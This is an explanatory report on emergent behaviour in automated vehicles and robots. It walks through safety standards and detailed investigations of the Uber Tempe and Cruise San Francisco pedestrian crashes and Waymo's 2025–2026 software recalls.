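# Emergent behaviour in robots and automated vehicles that share space with people

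## What emergent behaviour means in machines that move among people

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts or with its surroundings, and that nobody would predict from knowing the parts. The idea comes from the study of complex systems. Safety engineers have taken it up because robots and automated vehicles now work near people in streets, shops and factories, and sometimes do things that no designer specified.

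Driverless trains have run on London's Docklands Light Railway for decades, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) credits such railways with a good safety record. But their operators control the surroundings, with barriers to keep people off the tracks and signals to govern the trains. A city street has no such barriers, and a machine's task there is much harder to specify.

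*Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) calls a system complex if some of its behaviour emerges from interactions between its parts and could not have been predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. The rules take a minute to learn, but finding out what patterns they produce usually requires running the grid. "Predicted" is therefore best read as "worked out from the design", so behaviour that a simulation would have shown can still count as emergent. The drawback of this reading is that emergence then depends partly on how hard people looked.

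The usual everyday example is a motorway jam that no accident or roadworks caused. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, and each driver behind reacts late and brakes a little more, until cars further back stop. Every car works, and nobody has driven badly. The jam is a property of the traffic as a whole, so inspecting any single car would not explain it.

### Systemic failures and broken parts

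Classical safety analysis looks for broken parts. In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer works out what would happen if a given component failed, and repeats this for each component. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from the accident and works back to the faults that could cause it. Both methods can miss a systemic failure. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) defines this as a failure of the whole system caused by interactions between the behaviours of its components, or between the system and its environment. A systemic failure can happen without a broken component, although one may trigger it.

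Two aircraft examples from McDermid and colleagues show the difference between component and systemic failures. A tyre that bursts on landing because a badly made part has jammed the brake is an ordinary component failure. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 were systemic. A false sensor reading triggered flight-control software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots found it extremely hard to override. The sensor fault explains the deaths only in combination with the design of the software and the response of the crew. Simulator trials with pilots responding to failures might have uncovered the problem, which a study of the parts might have missed.

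Emergent behaviour is not always harmful. Drivers at a crowded junction can clear a path for an ambulance without anyone directing them. Burton and colleagues class this as self-organisation, closely related to spontaneous traffic jams.

### How an automated machine gets about

Most robots and automated vehicles repeat a cycle of sensing, predicting, planning and acting many times a second. Perception software uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to build a model of the surroundings, including objects such as cyclists and kerbs. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, planning software selects a path, and the motors, steering and brakes carry it out. McDermid and colleagues divide the same cycle into sense, understand, decide and act. The machine's actions affect what it senses next, because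 a pedestrian may step back or a driver may brake when it moves.

A machine's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others from data, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, to increase a numerical reward. A trained policy contains no line of code for a junction where the traffic lights have failed, so what the machine does there follows from the reward and the situations it met in training.

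Much of the vocabulary for automated vehicles comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as roads, weather, time of day and speed. *J3016* gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can shift during a trip. A system that needs visible lane markings may handle a short worn stretch by following the car ahead or a digital map, but be unable to continue if the worn stretch is longer.

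At the lower levels of automation, a person then takes over. At the higher levels, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might park on the shoulder, but SAE International also accepts a stop in the current lane.

The name therefore suggests more safety than the definition requires. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in live traffic. That may well be the best the damaged system can do, but a working system in the same car would have reached the shoulder. The post would separate the state that a damaged system can attain from the state that people should expect of the vehicle.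 Without that expected standard, any stop a system can manage counts as minimal risk, however poorly the system is designed. Others have since worked on the terminology. In December 2025 an industry group published a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025). A drafting change to United Nations rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

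A stuck vehicle can also request remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives it information or suggests a path, while the automated system keeps driving. In one *J3016* example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes in real time.

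Operators stress that the vehicle does not have to follow the advice. The trucking company Aurora wrote, in a reply published by the office of United States Senator Edward Markey, that its truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way. Every company Markey questioned made a similar claim about dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) answered that a federal investigation of an incident involving a car from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, casts doubt on that claim.

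### Four places where emergence starts

Some emergent behaviour begins inside a single machine, when modules that each work as designed interact badly. ISO (2022), the international standards body, gives the simple example of a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active. Subtler cases arise from how one module uses another's output. In the Tempe crash of 2018, the prediction software began a new prediction each time the perception software relabelled a woman pushing a bicycle.

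Emergent behaviour can also arise when a machine with a learned policy encounters a new situation. Training determines what the machine does in situations it has already encountered. In new ones it generalises from that training, and the result may be sensible or bizarre. Even designers who fully know the reward, the data and the network's structure have to run the machine to find out what it will do.

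Some effects appear only when there are many vehicles. A thousand cars with the same software may all respond to an odd event in the same way at the same moment, so a pause that would be harmless in one car blocks a district. In mixed fleets, the trouble comes from differences between vehicles. Burton and colleagues expect that linked vehicles from different makers, following different rules, will produce traffic that nobody can predict from any one maker's design.

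Pedestrians learn that a cautious car will yield, so they start stepping out in front of it. Drivers behind it may or may not learn that it brakes early. If engineers then retrain the car on records of those encounters, the car and the people around it are adapting to each other. Burton and colleagues treat the human road users in such a case as parts of a larger system that formed without a designer and has no clear boundary.

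That last point means that "system" can refer to different things. For an engineer tuning the brakes, it is a set of electronic components, while for a city it also includes the other traffic, the emergency services and the road. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine may be a success by the engineer's definition but a failure by the city's.

### Telling emergence from an ordinary bug

Many surprising failures come from ordinary faults, such as a programmer's mistake or a camera that could not pick out a dark object at night, and are not emergent. Calling them emergent makes them sound more sophisticated than they are and can excuse the people who should have caught them.

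To test for emergence, investigators can first ask whether any part departed from its specification and whether that alone accounts for the harm. If so, the cause is a fault or a bug, like the jammed brake. If every part met its specification, they can ask whether the limits of one part are still enough to explain what happened. ISO calls this a single-point functional insufficiency. Most gaps in perception belong here, as when a detector misses a pedestrian and everything downstream responds correctly to the incomplete scene it receives. The harm may be emergent if it required two or more elements together, each acceptable by itself, so that reviewing them separately would have found no problem. The elements may be two modules, two vehicles, or a vehicle and a person.

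The 737 MAX crashes show why the question must be whether the fault was *enough* to cause the crash. Neither aircraft would have crashed with a working sensor, so asking only whether repairing the part would have prevented the crash would wrongly classify both as part failures. Failures of learned policies are harder to classify. A network that mislabels an unfamiliar object has a perception gap, which more data may close. A policy that receives correct inputs and produces a manoeuvre nobody trained it to make is a better candidate for emergence. Real incidents often involve both, and the classification can depend on where investigators draw the boundary.

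### What designers intend and what they can specify

McDermid and colleagues use the example of a drive from York to London to explain why autonomous machines are hard to make safe. A human driver works out the details on the way, such as how long to wait behind a stopped bus or when to cross a solid line to get round a fallen branch. Nobody writes these details down for a human driver, but the developers of an autonomous machine must supply them, or a way of producing them, in advance.

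Burton and McDermid call the shortfall the semantic gap: what people intend, often vaguely, is more varied than any explicit specification. They trace it to an unpredictable environment, to the unpredictability of the system and its interactions with other machines and people, and to the transfer of decisions from humans to a machine that lacks their grasp of context. Machine learning lets engineers avoid writing a rule for every case, but the gap remains because they must express their intentions through a choice of training data and reward, where a mismatch is harder to spot than in a written rule. The gap also has legal effects, because it is hard to say who is at fault for a car's behaviour if nobody specified what the car should have done.

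ISO 26262, the older safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems on the assumption that the function they serve is safe, so it does not cover this problem. ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. It defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies in the specification or in the equipment's performance. For example, the specification might omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range might be too short.

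An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In the standard's own example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, even though none of its hardware has failed. This causes harm if another car is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. Engineers who apply the standard look for such conditions, change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate, and then argue that the conditions they have not found are rare enough. They continue monitoring after the vehicles enter service. The standard also covers remote assistance where it can lead to a hazard.

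ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, so the distinction between hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without them is partly a matter of classification. Burton and McDermid have more serious criticisms. Some unknown triggering conditions will always remain, and the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for them. It also covers only technical limitations and focuses on robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, although complex systems also need resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. And it applies only to series-production road vehicles, which excludes humanoid robots and robot swarms. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

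### The Burton and McDermid framework

McDermid and colleagues drew up a framework that covers more than the vehicle. It traces a chain from the causes of complexity, through its consequences, to systemic failure. Controls at design time or during operation can interrupt the chain, and exacerbating factors, such as conflicting laws, make it harder to interrupt. All this happens on three layers: governance (laws, regulators and standards), management (the organisations that build and run the machines), and the task and technical layer (the machines and the people who deal with them).

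The framework can be applied to Britain's "smart" motorways, where a red X above a lane means that the lane is closed. When Burton and colleagues wrote in 2021, the separate regulations for automated lane keeping systems did not address such signs and did not require the car to be able to change lanes. A car that complied with its own regulations could therefore continue down a closed lane, and human drivers who saw it pass the X might follow. It was also unclear who would be liable. The danger on the road is caused at the governance layer, where the two sets of rules come from different authorities. A tighter specification would help. A signal from the road telling every automated car to move the same way would also help, but it would give attackers a way in and create a weakness that many vehicles share.

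The framework is better for description than prediction. Its authors say that using it for analysis would first require adding explicit links between its elements. Its main use is to stop an inquiry from considering only the driver or the software when a regulator or a manager made the outcome likely.

### What shared space may change

Much of this applies to any complex technology, from power grids to trading software. Five further claims are about machines that move among people. These claims are hypotheses, and ordinary cars already have several of the features they describe, so we need evidence from recent incidents to tell whether automation adds anything.

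One claim is that the harm these machines cause is immediate and irreversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot's wrong answer, but a software update can't help a person whom a car has already struck. Deaths caused by human drivers are irreversible too, but the reliance on learning from vehicles in service may be new. If engineers discover unknown triggering conditions by watching vehicles on public roads, some of those discoveries will involve injuries.

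People may also be put at risk without having agreed to it. McDermid and colleagues describe some people as "unwilling or unknowing participants". These include bystanders, who are near the machine but neither operate it nor chose to use it. Pedestrians never individually consented to human drivers either. Lack of consent is a stronger objection when a company shifts risk from itself or its customers onto passers-by to test a product.

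Another claim is that stopping, the most familiar safeguard in machine safety, is not always safe. An emergency stop is usually enough to make a robot arm behind a factory fence safe. But a car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over.

There may also be no time for a person to approve each action. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Even with the shorter delay, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels some four metres during the round trip, not counting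 the time the assistant needs to think. Airbags also deploy without human approval, but an airbag has only one function, and its makers can test nearly every way of performing it.

Finally, people adjust their behaviour to the machine. Tests on a closed track, or against simulated pedestrians with fixed habits, measure its safety among people who have not yet adjusted. Once people adjust, the same software may be safer or more dangerous than the tests indicated.

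## Two pedestrian crashes in which no component failed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system was in control, with an operator behind the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

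The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Tempe crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the Uber system logged no sensor or system failure on the trip. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the San Francisco crash for Cruise, which later filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Both crashes are therefore candidates for systemic failure, and the records are detailed enough to test this.

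### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The Uber car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The system tracked her in some form until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table summarises the record NTSB investigators compiled from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
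| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

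The software never predicted that the woman would cross the road, although she was crossing it the whole time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the prediction method that led to this. The software combined a goal, which depended on the object's label, with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. Each time it relabelled the woman, it therefore lost the evidence that she was moving sideways.

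The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. A correct prediction for anyone crossing mid-block therefore depended on the tracking history, and changes of label erased that history.

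Even if the software had kept one label for the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the car's path. It briefly kept the label "vehicle" at 3.9 seconds before impact and "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", treated her as a stationary object, and planned to steer to the right of her. Three tenths of a second later she was fully in the lane, the car no longer had room to steer round her, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

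### Braking distance and the one-second delay

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, and the rate at which braking could build up, known as jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed. The system defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding at least one of these limits. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over.

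At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 metres

The car's recorded speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph over the next second, in which it covered about 18.7 metres. It travelled another 3.6 metres before hitting her at 39 mph. It therefore had about 22.3 metres in which to stop, and would have needed some four metres more even if it had braked instantly at Uber's limit.

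The jerk limit greatly lengthened the stopping distance. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained, and the car needs nearly 40 metres to stop. Tempe police found that the car itself could brake harder, averaging 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which gives a stopping distance of about 20.7 metres. That is just short enough in theory, but a brake lag of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin.

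Braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph and given her more time to get clear. With the jerk limit also in force, the impact speed would have been between 31 and 35 mph. If Uber's system could not avoid a crash within its limits when the one-second suppression period ended, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact speed. In Tempe, it did this with 0.2 seconds and less than four metres to go.

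By the same arithmetic, the prediction errors mattered more than the braking limits. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's limits. A system that had predicted her path by then could have stopped in time without exceeding them.

### Why the choices looked reasonable

Each of the prediction rules has a plausible justification. If the software has mislabelled an object, the object's old track may also be wrong, and carrying it over could produce a false prediction. Most unidentified objects near a road are things like bins and signs, and the NTSB notes that an unknown object's direction of travel is also unknown. Pavements are full of people who are not about to step into the road, and a car that predicted they would all cross would hardly move.

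Uber said it used the suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. That count does not separate those caused by needless braking from those caused by ordinary bad driving, but it explains why engineers would worry about sudden stops. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when a crash had become unavoidable.

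The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo and Uber both regarded the two systems as incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car let her walk past. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. The unmodified car would probably have done better than Uber's version.

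With the car's factory automatic braking off, the operator was the last protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

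The operator's inattention was her own failing, but Uber's emergency plan depended on her. The suppression began without an alert, so she had to take over in an emergency without any warning from the system. It also lasted only one second. Exponent cites reaction times of two to three seconds for unexpected hazards at night, so the pause could help only an operator who had already begun to react.

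The NTSB cites research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the worse its operator becomes at noticing when it fails. Better software therefore weakened Uber's main safeguard against software mistakes, the human operator. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors seldom reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, even though the few checks they made before the crash had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

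The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing.

### San Francisco: braking half a second too late

The evidence from San Francisco comes largely from the company's side. Cruise hired Exponent to study the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study its dealings with officials. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants, and that Cruise redacted Exponent's analysis so heavily that even the number of cameras on the car is missing. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports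 into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their findings against the company are therefore more credible.

The Cruise car, with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light changed, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossing the Cruise car's lane first. The car's software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. The prediction was right, but California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the person. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken that rule. The acceleration also left less time to respond to whatever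 happened next.

Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. By that point, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked each predicted path only against the Cruise car's route. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, or where one of them might end up.

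The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and carried her on its bonnet and roof. The Cruise car held its speed and then gently accelerated, and its tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in its lane, about six and a half metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had sent a braking command at that instant. It sent the command roughly half a second later, 0.25 seconds before contact, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

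By then the software was no longer responding to a pedestrian it had been tracking. It braked because there was an unidentified object in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible person. Koopman credits Cruise for that design choice.

Exponent also concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Its comparison with human drivers is more persuasive. An ordinary driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit her too, given the two to three seconds needed to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another second or so to brake. But faster reactions were a large part of the case for replacing human drivers, and Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing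 the standard, using the precision of a machine to excuse the acceleration and the limits of a human to excuse the late braking.

### The pullover

The car's left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later.

Cruise's software made an emergency stop and kept the car in place after the most severe collisions, and pulled over to the outermost lane after less severe ones. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which the software inferred from the tracks of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was low down in front of the bumper, largely hidden from the lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the impact as a side collision and selected the pullover.

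The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. The car drove off to find a better one and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

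Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software never registered a person underneath, but the mismatch between the wheel speeds eventually put the car into a degraded mode, which brought it to a final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within about five seconds. One later reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Some of them understood at least part of what had happened, but a gap of 0.05 seconds gave them no chance to act on it. Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that waiting for remote confirmation after such a crash could have avoided the dragging entirely.

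The pullover was meant to reduce risk by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, out of traffic. This makes sense after a side scrape, when the main danger is that another vehicle will hit a car left in a live lane. When someone is under the car, the main danger is that the car will move, and the manoeuvre included no reliable check for a person there. Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, its system should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. Moving needlessly may kill someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while by waiting needlessly.

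Cruise had faced months of public criticism over cars that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman guesses that the designers favoured moving because a quick pullover would address that complaint. If he is right, a measure meant to reduce obstruction contributed to the pedestrian's injuries. How much it contributed is less certain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the pullover increased the risk of further harm and "may have caused" it, while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries severely worse.

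### The hit-and-run defence

Cruise's account began with the Nissan, whose driver had hit a pedestrian and fled. Cruise was right that there would have been no accident without that driver, and some early news reports had left the Nissan out. Smith, who is harsh about the company's conduct, agrees that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an unfairly incomplete summary. Cruise staff also called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the woman through the first collision, and the scenario was described as an "insane hypothetical".

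Koopman replies that a robotaxi will regularly meet dangers created by others, and that being safe includes coping with them. The Cruise car's software had the information to recognise a dangerous situation in the next lane but did nothing with it, a weakness that could matter even without a freak collision. In a more ordinary scenario that Koopman suggests, the woman notices the Nissan and runs back towards the pavement, crossing in front of the Cruise car.

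He also thinks that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The woman had been in clear view of the car's sensors for more than half a minute. When the tracking failed, the software continued as if she were no longer nearby, although a person a car just hit a few feet away cannot have gone far. Keeping a record that someone is nearby at an unknown position is much easier than tracking a body through the air.

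The company's defence is reasonable for the first impact, at least by the standard of an ordinary driver, but it fails for the dragging. Exponent itself wrote that an alert human would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What Uber and Cruise changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay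 on, which suggests that engineering work could resolve the incompatibility. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software. The simulated car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of general safety, because the engineers knew which case the software had to pass. Uber also told NTSB that false alarms had not increased without the suppression, but it was now testing at 25 mph, and the Tempe car had been travelling at 45 mph. Uber sold the division to Aurora, the automated trucking company, in a deal announced in December 2020.

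Cruise had a software change ready within a month. On 2 November 2023 it filed a recall covering 950 vehicles, stating that the new version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. By then, Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was a bigger problem than the software. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the morning after the crash, but staff briefed regulators that day without mentioning it, and the company showed journalists a video that left it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but that a poor internet connection had interfered. It found that Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators but had failed in its duty to tell them. The firm did not interview the regulators, who remembered the meeting differently.

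The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere. The chief executive resigned and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. General Motors later shut Cruise down, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging did more to close the operation than the crash did.

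### Emergent behaviour or foreseeable error?

In Tempe, every part met its specification. In San Francisco, the hardware and software worked as designed but relied on a map with a mislabelled lane edge. Such an error is harmless on almost every trip, and here it caused harm only in combination with a misread impact and a person under the car. In Tempe, the changing label for the pedestrian would have mattered much less if the software had kept the tracking history. Both crashes came from interactions among the machine's parts and with the people nearby, and both fit the definition of a systemic failure.

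Emergent behaviour must also be unpredictable from the parts, and the Tempe crash does not meet that standard. Anyone could have worked out from the tracking rule alone what would happen to an object whose label kept changing. Nor was every choice acceptable by itself. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks, even though the company had used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect them, operators told NTSB that they met such people routinely, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

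The San Francisco crash is the better candidate for emergent behaviour. Nobody would have predicted that a Nissan would throw a woman across a lane, that only her bent leg would be visible to the lidar, and that the map would be wrong at that spot. But almost every accident is unforeseeable at that level of detail. Engineers needed to foresee only that a car might hit something its software treated as a possible person and then be unable to locate that person. A rule that the car stay still until someone had looked would have covered that situation, whatever led up to it.

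Such rules look easier to adopt in hindsight than they are. Engineers can think of hundreds of them, each with drawbacks, and two of the worst features in these crashes were safeguards. Uber suppressed braking to protect people from false alarms, and Cruise's car pulled over to protect people from a stationary vehicle. A review that compared each safeguard with the danger it was meant to prevent could have approved both. They caused harm when the danger was a different one, and such conflicts are laborious to look for because the number of combinations grows so quickly. The word "emergent" is of some use in describing this problem, but it does not excuse leaving jaywalkers out of the software of a car that drives in cities.

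The companies that came after Cruise do not have the excuse of surprise that its engineers may have had. Eight months after the San Francisco crash, according to Issues in Science and Technology, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier on a turn and, like Cruise's car, responded by pulling over. It kept going with the barrier caught on it and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped.

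## Waymo's software repairs and the incidents that followed them, 2025–2026

By November 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars and was giving over half a million rides a week. In the previous twelve months it had filed the five software recalls in the table below. In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and changes its software to remedy the defect. Two of the behaviours Waymo reported, driving past stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes, continued after it had installed a repair.

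| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | Software update, finished before the filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Still in development; freeway rides suspended |
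| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after an officer's signal to stop | Software update, finished before the filing |

US law requires a recall even when the company has already fixed the defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier example, in which Waymo's cars had hit chains and gates at low speed. Waymo updated every car by the end of December and filed the recall months later. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it has no customers to notify, and nobody has to take a car to a garage. But it still has to describe the defect and the remedy publicly, and NHTSA requires eight consecutive quarterly progress reports. The regulator can also reopen the matter if it doubts that the remedy worked, as it did with the school buses.

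### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. The car passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA, and had no safety operator aboard. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

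The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. By 5 December the count was 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta, and nobody had been hurt.

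Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect report it filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the road while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

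This case fits the definition of emergent behaviour best of all the Waymo cases. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the feature had not caused this problem before. The change to the prediction method had no obvious connection with stop arms. Engineers reviewing either the feature or the change alone could reasonably have approved it.

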